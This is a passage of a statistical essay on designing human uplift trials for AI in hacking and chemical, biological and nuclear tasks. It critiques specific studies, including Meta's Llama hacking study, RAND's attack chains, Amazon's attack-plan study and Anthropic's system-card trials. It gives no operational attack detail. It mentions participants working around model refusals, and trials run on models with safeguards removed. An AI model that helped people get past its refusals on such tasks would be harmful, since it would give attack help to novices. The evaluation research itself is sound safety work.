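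Freeman showed in 1989 that the procedure produces too many false positives even when there is no carryover. Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, illustrates this with 1,000 simulated trials in which the treatments were identical and nothing carried over. A 5% test should give about 50 false positives, but the two-stage procedure gave 91. The comparison of first periods was significant in 48 of the 99 trials where the first test had wrongly detected carryover. Freeman also found that larger samples don't help, because the procedure then performs poorly at smaller amounts of carryover.

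Dwan and colleagues now advise against testing for carryover and ask researchers to explain why they expect it to be negligible. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, reports that the two-stage procedure is still in use. In drug trials, researchers can justify assuming negligible carryover from what they know about how the body clears the drug, but the learning experiments above make that assumption hard to justify for AI.

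### Designs that allow for carryover

The simplest remedy is to decide in advance to analyse only the first period, when nothing can have carried over yet. This turns the crossover into a parallel trial, which in the forty-volunteer example would need four times as many people for the same precision. A team that plans to do this has little reason to run a second period, and could use the time for a longer task.

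Researchers who only want to know whether AI helps at all may still prefer the crossover. If people keep part of the gain, the estimate shrinks, but its standard error is still smaller than a parallel trial's. In this example, the crossover is more likely to detect an effect unless people keep the entire gain, in which case the two designs are equally likely to detect it. If AI has no effect, there is no gain to keep, so retention alone can't create a false positive. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) works out a similar trade-off, using an HIV prevention trial that had no washout because withholding protection would have been unethical. But decisions about dangerous capabilities usually depend on the size of the effect, which the crossover underestimates when people keep some of the gain.

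Another remedy is to have everyone work without AI first, as Meta did in its hacking study. On its own, though, this order mixes the effect of AI with the effect of practice. Adding a group that never gets AI solves this problem. Everyone does the first task without AI, and then a random half do the second task with it. The other half show how much people improve through practice alone, and nobody has to work without AI after having had it.

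The two tasks don't have to be equally difficult, since everyone does them in the same order. The first result serves as a measure of each person's ability, much as developers' forecasts did in METR's trial. If r is again the share of variance that comes from stable differences between people, this design needs 2(1 + r) times as many participants as a crossover, or 120 instead of 40 when r is 0.5. Half of them never use AI during the trial, which may make recruitment harder, though the team could offer them access afterwards. The result also applies only to people who have recently attempted a similar task by themselves, and they may ask the AI better questions than a beginner would.

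Researchers can also add sequences that repeat a condition. Reed describes Balaam's design, which has four groups: AI then no AI, no AI then AI, AI twice, and no AI twice. Researchers can use the groups that stay in one condition to estimate carryover and then subtract it. But if the analysis uses only the differences within each person, the design needs four times as many participants as an ordinary crossover.

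In theory, a three-period version looks much better. Half the participants do one task with AI and then two without it, while the other half do one without AI and then two with it. For each person, the researcher doubles the first result and subtracts the other two. The difference between the groups' averages, divided by four, estimates the effect of AI, and the carryover terms cancel. The trial needs three-quarters as many participants as a two-period crossover, but it requires a third matched task and another hour from everyone.

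Both corrections assume that carryover is the same whichever condition follows, and the three-period one also assumes that it disappears after one period. These assumptions fit knowledge poorly. Someone who has learned a method from AI can use it in every later period without AI, but gains little from it while AI is there to do the work. Suppose the method adds K points whenever the person works without AI, and nothing when they have it. Both designs then give an estimate of E − K/2, which has the same bias as the ordinary crossover estimate. Senn argues more generally in *Is the ‘simple carry‐over’ model useful?* that such models offer no guaranteed protection and can't replace a good reason to expect little carryover.

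Repeated conditions are more useful for measuring what people retain. Comparing the second results of people who had AI only the first time with those of people who never had it shows directly whether AI left people better or worse at working alone. Because this compares different people, it is as imprecise as a small pilot when each group has only ten. A team studying a risky task may still want to recruit enough people for this comparison, because it would show how much of the danger remains after a user loses access to the model.

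## Hacking and biology studies that tested the same people with and without AI

At least five studies since 2024 have tested the same people with and without AI on hacking, other security work or questions related to weapons. The models they name are far behind those of late 2026, so the studies are useful for their methods but not for estimating present risk.

### Meta's hacking study

In July 2024, Meta released its model Llama 3 405B and published a study of whether the model helps people break into computers (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). 62 Meta employees spent an hour attacking a practice computer with a search engine but no AI. After a short break, they had another hour to attack a different practice computer with both the search engine and Llama. Half had hacking experience, and the other half, the novices, had technical backgrounds but weren't security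 experts.

Each attack had four phases, from finding the target to taking full control of it. The novices completed 32 phases in the first hour, without AI, and 39 in the second, with AI, an increase of 22%. They were about 9 minutes faster with AI on phases that the same novice reached in both hours. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with AI and were about 2 minutes faster on comparable ones. None of these differences was statistically significant.

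Everyone used AI second, so the 22% combines the effect of AI with the effect of having just spent an hour on a similar attack. The table shows how the estimate for novices depends on how well they would have done in a second hour without AI.

| Second hour without AI, compared with the first | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|
| 10% fewer phases | 35% more phases |
| No change | 22% more |
| 22% more phases | None |
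| 40% more phases | 13% fewer |

The study has no data for choosing between these rows. Practice could easily help novices a lot, because someone who works out how to scan a computer in the first hour can do it again in the second. It should matter less to people who have attacked many such computers before. Practice alone could therefore explain why the novices improved and the experts didn't, so the difference is poor evidence that AI helps novices more than experts.

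Wan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have reused methods from the first hour. They also list reasons why the second hour might have gone worse. Some early sessions overran, so people may have been rushing to get to other meetings, and one participant let the model finish its long answers so that the observers would have the complete text. An outage also forced seven experts to do their second hour on a later day. These problems bias the result in different directions, by unknown amounts.

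Meta did randomise which computer came first, so it used two of the four sequences in the earlier table, the two in which AI comes second. Using all four would have required no extra people. If practice adds 22% and AI adds nothing, people who get AI second complete 22% more phases with it, and people who get AI first complete 18% fewer, which averages out to no effect. Carryover could then bias the estimate, but only by half the difference between the conditions, whereas the fixed order adds the whole effect of practice. (RAND's later hacking trial avoided both problems by giving each person one condition.)

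There is little evidence that the two computers were equally hard. Both came from Hack The Box, a training site whose users rate the difficulty of each machine, and most ratings were in the three easiest of ten categories. Because the computers were randomly assigned, a difference in difficulty matters less for the average. Wan and colleagues also chose computers that required different attacks, which limits how much solving the first helps with the second. But the different attacks also make it more likely that AI helps more with one computer than the other, which the combined results can't show.

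Of the 85 people scheduled to attend, 62 completed both hours. Wan and colleagues don't report how many of the other 23 never turned up and how many left partway through. The difference matters because when people leave after a bad first hour without AI, their poor results are missing from the comparison. Some of them were just unlucky and would have done better in the second hour, so leaving them out would make AI appear to help less than it does.

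The sample was also too small to rule out a large benefit. The novices' gain averaged 0.23 phases per person. If individual changes had a standard deviation of one phase, the 95% interval would run from about 14% fewer phases to 57% more. No novice completed the last phase in either hour, so the study can't show whether AI helps novices take full control of a computer. Wan and colleagues nevertheless call the uplift "negligible" in the body of the paper. In the appendix, they conclude more accurately that they can't tell whether AI, chance or bias caused the difference.

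Participants' own impressions would not have shown reliably how much AI helped. Of the 31 novices, 22 felt they learned faster or more efficiently with AI. But across the study, people's ratings of how much it helped them reach their goals were almost unrelated to how much faster they were with it (a correlation of 0.04).

### Security studies that randomised the order

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, ran a fuller crossover with 24 experts and 24 novices in reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its original code. Each person analysed two programs in random order and had AI models from the GPT-4o era for one of them, chosen at random. They then explained in writing how to extract a secret from each program, and two researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 8.

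The team put much more work into matching the tasks than Meta did. Both programs had 26 functions and were close in length, cyclomatic complexity and a standard measure of how hard code is to understand. Thirteen experts helped design them, and nearly nine in ten participants later agreed that the programs were similarly difficult. Scores without AI didn't differ significantly between the two (p = 0.68).

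But over all attempts, with and without AI, participants averaged 4.6 points on one program and 3.3 on the other. If scores without AI were similar, and about half the attempts at each program used AI, then scores with AI must have differed by roughly 2.5 points. AI would then have helped far more with one program than with the other, which is the problem that can't be found by matching programs for difficulty.

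The main result was that the novices' "understanding rate", their score divided by the minutes they took, rose by 98% with AI. The experts' rate barely changed. Practice is unlikely to explain the novices' gain because the order was random. The rate is a questionable measure, though, because someone who gives up after 10 minutes with one point gets a higher rate than someone who earns six points in 70 minutes.

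Basque and colleagues analysed the results as if different people had worked with and without AI, arguing that the programs were too different for work on one to influence work on the other. That is a good reason to expect little carryover, but treating each person's two results as unrelated still loses much of the crossover's precision. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) later compared these human results with those of AI agents working alone on the same two programs.

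Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, used defensive tasks and tried both random and fixed orders for the AI and no-AI conditions. In their email experiment, 34 people judged whether messages were fraudulent, three with AI and three without, with the order of the two conditions randomized. People who used AI first appeared to have learned from it before working alone, and this kind of carryover makes a crossover understate uplift.

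In Tariq and colleagues' network experiment, 24 people looked for signs of intrusion in traffic records, all working first without AI and then with it. The researchers fixed the order because the task was demanding and they wanted to avoid tiring people and confounding the results. I don't think a fixed order helps with either, because people are just as tired in the second half and their tiredness always affects the results with AI.

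### Revising a plan with AI

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon asked 527 non-experts to write plans for a fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Participants worked on the same task twice. Nobody carried out any part of a plan, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

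A "crossover" group wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. Two other groups took part only on the first day, one with AI and one without. Gupta and colleagues could estimate two effects with this design. "Generative uplift", an ordinary parallel comparison, is how much better first-day plans were with AI than without. "Revisionist uplift" is how much the crossover group's plans improved on the second day.

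The estimate of revisionist uplift has a more serious version of the flaw in Meta's study. Another day's work would usually improve a plan even without AI, but nobody in the study revised a plan that way. The people who went home after writing a plan without AI could have provided this comparison by coming back for a second day to revise it.

Amazon's rule for "material" uplift gives some protection, because at least one measure of plan quality had to improve significantly, and by at least 10% of its scale, in both comparisons. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In the chemical plans, revision with AI improved some scores for the non-scientific parts, but a second day's work could explain that.

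The same rule can miss real uplift. A model that helps people starting from nothing, but can't improve a plan they already have, would not meet the rule. This is a realistic concern, because in at least one of the four domains the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions.

### Many questions in place of a matched pair

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used about 200 unequal tasks, so there was no need to build two equal ones. The study, by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covered eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through six sets of questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using the internet without AI.

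Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on the two sets of longer exercises. Each was randomly assigned to a single condition, either with or without AI. Participants with AI could use several 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To see how many questions can replace a matched pair, suppose each of ten people answers 40 questions, half of them with AI. Some questions are much harder than others, but the hard ones will usually be spread fairly evenly over the two conditions. The analysis can correct for much of the remaining imbalance with the model

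log-odds of a correct answer = person + question + effect of AI.

The question term serves the same purpose as the task term in a two-task crossover. Using many questions also makes it safer to generalise to others of the same kind.

The question term works best when people have attempted each question in both conditions. Zhang and colleagues list only two participants for most questions. If chance decides each participant's condition separately, both will be in the same condition half the time, and the question then offers no direct comparison. A better plan is to give every question to one person with AI and one without, and toss a coin to decide who gets AI.

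Zhang and colleagues describe a model with person and question terms for their analysis of what participants wrote. For the main accuracy result, they say only that they adjusted "for variability".

### Why alternation is weaker than a coin toss

Alternating kept the number of questions with and without AI nearly equal for each person. It also spread the effects of changes during the study, such as practice and the release of Claude Opus 4 halfway through, over both conditions. But participants could predict whether they would have AI for their next question. They picked questions from a shared spreadsheet, and were supposed to choose the set with the fewest completed answers. Someone who broke that rule could have saved a hard-looking question for a turn with AI, much as METR's developers withheld tasks. Tossing a coin after each person had chosen a question would have prevented this.

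Alternation also means that almost every question without AI comes straight after one with it. If losing AI makes people less persistent, nearly all of the no-AI results are affected, and too few unaffected ones are left for comparison. This was a real risk in this study because participants could stop once they felt they had made no progress since the last checkpoint, and their pay of $28 an hour didn't depend on their answers.

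One remedy is to group each person's questions into successive pairs, with one question answered with AI and the other without, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which comes first. This keeps the number of questions in each condition equal, and about a quarter of the no-AI questions will follow another no-AI question. The researchers can compare those with the other no-AI questions to look for carryover.

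### What depends on ten people

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval as one for an odds ratio, and 4.16 also makes sense only as an odds ratio, because accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.5 times as high. If accuracy without AI is 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of between 12% and 27%.

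This result depends mostly on the ten people who alternated. Based on the numbers of questions and participants in the paper, they made at least 85% of all attempts, and only they worked on six of the eight sets. They may not be typical novices, because most were on-site staff and some participants in the study had experience testing AI models or writing prompts.

Asking more questions can't make up for testing too few people. Suppose the effect of AI varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, which would put about two-thirds of people between odds ratios of 2.5 and 6.9. If the published interval doesn't account for this variation, a more accurate interval would be about 2.2 to 8.0. AI clearly helped these ten people and would very probably have helped others like them, but the size of the effect is less certain than the published interval suggests.

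The 47 people who stayed in one condition had more mixed results. On one coding exercise, the average score was 78% with AI and 17% without. On another, nobody scored any points. On a long virology exercise, people averaged 53% with AI and 58% without, possibly because everyone had received the most useful scientific paper in advance.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The percentages in that part of the paper fit a total of 77 participants, but only 57 people took part in the whole study, so the analysis seems to have counted some people more than once. It also counted anyone who didn't mention a difficulty in their notes as having had none.

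### Novices with AI, AI alone and experts

The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49% alone and novices with AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research, the scores were 61% and 42%. A novice who copied a good model's answers would have done better than the participants, so the measured uplift is lower than the models made possible.

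The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a long conversation with a model is more valuable when questions are open-ended. I doubt this result is strong enough to support that idea, because it comes from only 18 questions and the researchers stopped collecting answers early after some participants found the questions online. The models also had to answer from a single prompt, while people had up to four hours.

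Novices with AI also scored higher than experts without it on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had at least an hour and a half.

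## Why most trials of risky tasks give each person one condition

In two large trials published in 2026, one on laboratory biology and one on hacking, each participant worked either with AI or without it. A crossover design would have been close to impossible for the biology trial, and possible for the hacking trial only with different tasks.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* followed 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together model a viral reverse genetics workflow, in which a researcher makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers chose materials that don't cause disease and kept the tasks biologically separate so the results couldn't be combined into anything dangerous. They randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and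 76 to the internet-only group.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing) and two harder tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results leaned in AI's favour. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added a model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people count at every step and anyone who reached a late step had also passed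 the early ones. For each task taken separately, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. The AI models of mid-2025 probably helped a little, but the trial was too small to show how much.

### Why that trial couldn't be a crossover

A crossover would have needed a second workflow. If that workflow had used a different harmless virus, participants would have repeated most of the skills they had just learned. One of these skills was pipetting, which participants were tested on before the core tasks. Those who passed typically needed eight attempts without AI and five with it. They would still have had some of that skill two months later, even after a washout period.

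A workflow that required different skills would reduce this carryover, but its difficulty would be unknown. The researchers' planning figures show how far off estimates of difficulty can be, even after expert advice and pilot testing.

| Task | Expected without AI | Observed without AI | Expected with AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| First harder task | 59% | 18% | 86% | 16% |
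| Second harder task | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 19% | 7% | 40% | 5% |

The planners expected 53% of people to succeed at cell culture without AI and 59% to succeed at the first harder task, which would have made the two a good matched pair. In the trial, one was three times as hard as the other. The planners were also wrong about where AI would help. They expected gains of 5 percentage points on cell culture and 27 on the first harder task, but the observed differences were +14 and −3. Biologists and experienced forecasters in a companion study were somewhat more accurate, but they still expected 12% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it.

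The researchers also could not have switched AI on and off between the stages of a single workflow. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt the second, harder task, so anyone who failed without AI would never have reached the stage where they were due to have it. Those who reached it would have brought skills learned under the other condition.

Time was another obstacle, because two full workflows would have taken each person sixteen weeks, or 312 hours. In the actual trial, 25 of the 153 participants (16%) left early or missed too many sessions. If the same share had dropped out of each half of a crossover, only about 107 people would have had two complete results. The losses probably would have been uneven, because half of the participants would have faced eight weeks without AI after eight weeks with it.

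Dividing the existing eight weeks into two periods wouldn't have worked either. Half of the AI group had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, and half of the internet group by day 45. Most people would not have finished the first core task within a four-week period.

A longer trial also gives AI companies more time to change their products. Participants in the AI group got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through the trial. In a sixteen-week crossover, people who had AI second would have used newer models than those who had it first, and the estimated effect would have been an average over both sets of models.

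### RAND's attack chains

The hacking trial had fewer of these problems. RAND divided its 157 participants equally between an AI group, which used chatbots from 2025, and a control group. Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of steps leading to a complete attack on a practice system.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. RAND describes its estimates as generally not statistically significant. If about half of the participants were novices and about half of those finished the easiest chain, the interval around the 18-point gain would run from roughly −4 to +40 points. The 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would be even less certain.

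A team can reasonably ask volunteers for a second day of work, and can build new practice systems far more easily than a new laboratory workflow. But RAND's three chains didn't include a usable pair. Pairing the easiest chain with one that nobody finished would have given novices an average gain of 9 points, half their gain on the easiest chain. For a usable pair, RAND would have had to build another easy chain that required different attacks.

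Carryover would probably still have been a problem. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, and thinks that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to keep going. A novice would still have those basic skills on the second day. By the earlier formula, if novices had kept the whole gain after losing AI, a crossover would have measured 9 points instead of 18.

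### When almost nobody succeeds

Suppose the laboratory trial had somehow been a crossover, with two equally hard workflows, no carryover and no drop-out. About 6% of people succeed in each condition. If success in one condition is unrelated to success in the other, the chance that a person succeeds in exactly one is

0.06 × 0.94 + 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113,

which is about 17 of the 153 participants. Another 135 would fail twice, and perhaps one would succeed twice. Those 136 people did the same with AI as without it, so a paired comparison can't use them to tell which condition is better. It depends entirely on how the other 17 divide. If AI makes no difference, they should split about evenly, and the split would have to be at least 13 to 4 to be statistically significant. In other words, AI would have to roughly triple the success rate in the sample before the trial could detect an effect.

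The crossover would still be more precise than a parallel trial with the same 153 people, because it would produce twice as many results. But it would save little or no laboratory time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%, a parallel trial needs about 710 people doing one workflow each, while a crossover needs about 360 people doing two each, or 720 workflows.

This calculation slightly underrates the crossover, because capable people are more likely to succeed in both conditions. But when success is rare, yes-or-no results hide most of the differences between people. If a person's underlying performance on the two workflows has a correlation of 0.5, their yes-or-no results have a correlation of only about 0.2 at a 6% success rate. For the same amount of work per person, a parallel trial then needs about 1.5 times as many people as a crossover. It would need three times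 as many if researchers could measure performance on a continuous scale, with the correlation still at 0.5.

A floor effect weakens both designs and removes much of the reason for choosing a crossover. The laboratory trial's researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Dangerous material is hard to pilot

The earlier pilot calculations showed that demonstrating that two programming exercises are about equally hard takes more than a hundred people per task. In a laboratory, each of those people would need weeks of bench space. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, itself a report on a pilot, reports that such studies can take months to plan and run.

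Secrecy makes tasks even harder to match. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so other teams can't reuse those tasks or check how hard they are. By contrast, anyone can download programming exercises that thousands of people have already tried.

The participants themselves also pose a risk. Anthropic's biology trials use versions of its models without the usual safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Each pilot volunteer in the AI condition is therefore one more person who practises planning something dangerous with such a model. A crossover would also give AI to every participant, including those who would have been controls in a parallel trial.

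### The trials that AI companies run

Most of the companies' own trials are too small to compare two groups convincingly, let alone to support a matched pair of tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed seven AI developers and found a reported trial from only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The list omits the hacking study that Meta had published a year earlier.

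Anthropic has since described several more trials in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two, and the June card for Claude Mythos 5 covers another two.

| Model and task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: written virology protocol | 12 people, plus 10 with an older model | 6 people |
| Mythos Preview: biological attack scenario | 10 people | None described |
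| Mythos 5: chemical attack scenario | 7 people | 3 people |
| Mythos 5: biological attack scenario | 5 teams of three | None described |

In the protocol trial, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write out a procedure, which graders checked for 18 critical failures. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, significantly fewer than the internet-only group. People with the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, while an earlier group with the still older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6. The gap between the Opus groups more likely came from differences between the groups than from Opus 4.6 being less helpful. The groups were made up of different people, about ten in each, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

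A crossover would have kept differences between people out of the comparison, but it would have needed a second task. A protocol for a second virus would have needed its own marking scheme and might have been far easier or harder than the first.

The chemistry trial had three people in its control group. There are only 120 ways to divide ten people into groups of seven and three, so a result can be statistically significant only if nearly everyone with AI does better than everyone without it. The card says that Mythos 5 gave "significant uplift" over the control group, but doesn't say whether "significant" means statistically significant.

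Some of Anthropic's exercises use graders' estimates instead of a control group. For Mythos 5, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, spent 16 hours designing a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI, but METR's first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. Two of the three teams led by general biologists beat all three teams led by specialists in plant disease. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five teams for Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. Both exercises had too few teams to show reliably how far AI makes up for missing expertise.

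Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 describes no group that worked without AI. It says Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the result is unlikely to change the risk assessment. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about the model but notes that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. It asks for more of them, but warns that such evaluations may become impractical as models improve faster.

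Evaluations of OpenAI's recent models also rely on methods other than controlled trials. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* describes running models at their maximum reasoning effort to find the upper limit of what they can do. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that one of these models gave "meaningful expert uplift", based on the judgement of SecureBio's own biologists after using it. Expert judgement is useful for finding a model's mistakes, but it is a poor substitute for a control group in measuring how much the model helps.

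UK AISI has shown that a parallel trial can be informative when the task is short enough to recruit many people. The almost fivefold benefit in its protocol-writing trial, mentioned earlier, was an odds ratio of 4.7 (interval 2.8 to 7.9). A simple comparison of two equal groups would need at least about 260 people to produce an interval that narrow. The limit on risk ratios doesn't apply to odds ratios, so the result could reflect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 34% or from 50% to 82%.

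### Short hacking challenges can be crossed

Much of this doesn't apply to small security puzzles, in which participants break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Software can mark the answers and reset the system for the next person. These puzzles are also plentiful. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes 50 new ones that Google DeepMind's researchers built. A single three-day competition had 36, in nine technical areas and at four levels of difficulty, according to *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026).

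That competition was a missed opportunity to compare each team's results with and without AI. It instead compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, and found that AI went with better results among experienced teams and worse results among less skilled ones. But the organisers hadn't assigned AI at random, and RAND's randomised trial leaned the other way, towards larger gains for novices. The organisers could have drawn 18 of the 36 challenges at random for each team and allowed AI only on those. Enforcing that rule would have been difficult in an online competition, but it is feasible in a supervised room.

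Short challenges test separate skills, and someone who can solve each challenge may be unable to combine those skills into an attack. But RAND recommends that future measurements focus on "key bottleneck tasks", where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Bottleneck tasks are shorter than whole attacks, so a team that follows this advice can often use a crossover.

A parallel trial isn't always more accurate than a crossover, even where carryover is likely. Suppose RAND had tested 78 novices on two equally hard chains, with a true gain of 18 points, a success rate of about 50% and a correlation of 0.3 between each person's two results. The table compares the typical error of each design from bias and chance combined.

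| Design | Average estimate | Error from chance | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel trial | 18 points | 11 points | 11 points |
| Crossover, people keep half of the gain | 13.5 points | 7 points | 8 points |
| Crossover, people keep all of the gain | 9 points | 7 points | 11 points |

The crossover is at least as accurate in this example, even in the worst case. But recruiting more people doesn't reduce its error from carryover, and its confidence interval doesn't include that error, whereas a parallel trial's interval does show how uncertain the estimate is.

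### When AI can do the task alone

A few months after the hacking trial ended, RAND gave the same challenges to AI agents (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The researchers used Claude Code, which can run commands by itself, with the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck. Human participants had almost never finished the harder chains in eight hours, even with AI.

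The agents used newer models and could act on the practice systems directly, while those participants had to work through a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show that the participants held their AI back. The runs also weren't all independent. One model used progress that a different model had left on a target, so an AI-alone arm needs a fresh copy of the system for every run.

Still, the result changes what a human trial of these challenges could measure. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of runs alone and 5% of novices succeed without AI. If novices hand the task to the agent, the uplift will be 90 percentage points. Researchers can measure the agent's 95% in an afternoon without recruiting anyone, so the AI group only adds information about how many people fail to get the agent to do the work. They might be unable to install it, interfere with a correct solution, or give up when it refuses.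 (Half of the AI group in RAND's trial had at least one refusal, and 40% of those people needed three or more further attempts.) These obstacles matter for judging risk, but measuring them doesn't show whether AI makes people better at hacking.

Comparisons between groups of users also become misleading. If 60% of experts succeed without AI and 95% succeed with it, their uplift is 35 points, compared with 90 for novices. AI appears to help novices far more only because both groups end up with the same success rate. For the same reason, the trial can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

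A crossover loses its main advantage, precision, when nearly everyone succeeds with AI. The precision comes from using each person's result with AI to help predict how they would do without it, and a result that nearly everyone shares is almost no help. The uncertainty then comes mostly from the no-AI condition, so the team would learn more by having nearly all its volunteers work without AI.

The tasks best suited to a crossover were among the first to reach this point. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* reports that five of eight teams of AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges in an April 2025 competition. AI is also getting better at longer tasks. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, and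 each generation did better than the last. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests probably need people who actively defend the system. Such tests cost much more to build, and their difficulty depends on how good the defenders are, so making two equally difficult versions would be even harder.

Trials of written biology tasks may also stop needing people in the AI condition. In Anthropic's protocol trial, five runs of Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the biologists who used it. Trials of laboratory work still need people in that condition because a chatbot can't handle cells or pipettes. However, a second, equally hard task is most difficult to find for such work.

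## What to do when a risky task has no equally hard twin

A team with only one usable risky task can't use it to compare volunteers with themselves. The team can still recover some of the precision that a matched pair would have given, and where it can't, it can calculate how large an error the missing pair might have caused. Most of these methods work better in combination.

### Many short items

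If the skill breaks down into short questions or puzzles, no item needs a twin. The team writes a few dozen items, and each person does a randomly chosen half of them with AI. The analysis then estimates how hard each item is.

Suppose item difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. If a person does one item with AI and one without, their difficulties will typically differ by 1.41, which changes the odds of success by a factor of about four. With twenty items in each condition, the average difficulties typically differ by 0.32, a factor of 1.4. If twelve people each get their own random draw of items, the difference across the whole trial shrinks to about 0.09, a factor of 1.1, before any correction in the analysis.

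A statistical model with person and question terms, like the one described earlier for biology questions, can make the correction. Examiners use these item response models to compare candidates who sat different papers. In an uplift trial, the model can give each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI, and the average gap between them is the uplift. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) fitted such a model to the answers of 667 people who solved reasoning tasks with and without AI. Access to GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and access to Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker AI model, raised it by 23. The two abilities were distinct, and people who were better at working out what others know did better with AI but not alone.

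Riedl and Weidmann also found that AI was especially useful on difficult tasks. A pool of easy items could therefore understate uplift on a hard task, so the items should be about as hard as the steps they stand in for. But difficulty is hardest to estimate for hard items. If twenty people try an item without AI and half succeed, the standard error of its difficulty is about 0.45, a factor of 1.6 in the odds. If only one succeeds, it is about 1.03, a factor of 2.8. If nobody does, we can only put a lower limit on the difficulty.

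A long list of items also can't make up for a short list of people. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised study in which five people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 published papers, some with the help of AI agents. The help had a statistically significant benefit, but the sample was too small to investigate whether it was confined to some fields. All five were also coauthors of the study, so they may have tried harder in the condition they expected to do well. (They kept detailed logs of their sessions and published them, which lets others look for signs of this.)

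Most of the effort goes into writing the items and keeping their answers off the internet. Even with a good pool, scores are weak evidence of whether someone could combine the separate skills, and for a laboratory procedure there may be no short items that test the relevant skill.

### Segments that everyone can attempt

For a task that takes days, the team can instead split the work into stages and let everyone attempt every stage. Someone who fails the first stage starts the second from a correct result that the staff have prepared.

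Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory made this recommendation after running a pilot that did not follow it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes ten employees with no laboratory experience trying to make a common laboratory bacterium produce a harmless protein. The researchers randomly assigned five of them to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. The work took three days, each day's work depended on the previous day's, and everyone was allowed a second attempt.

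| | AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one, first attempt | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Passed day two, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
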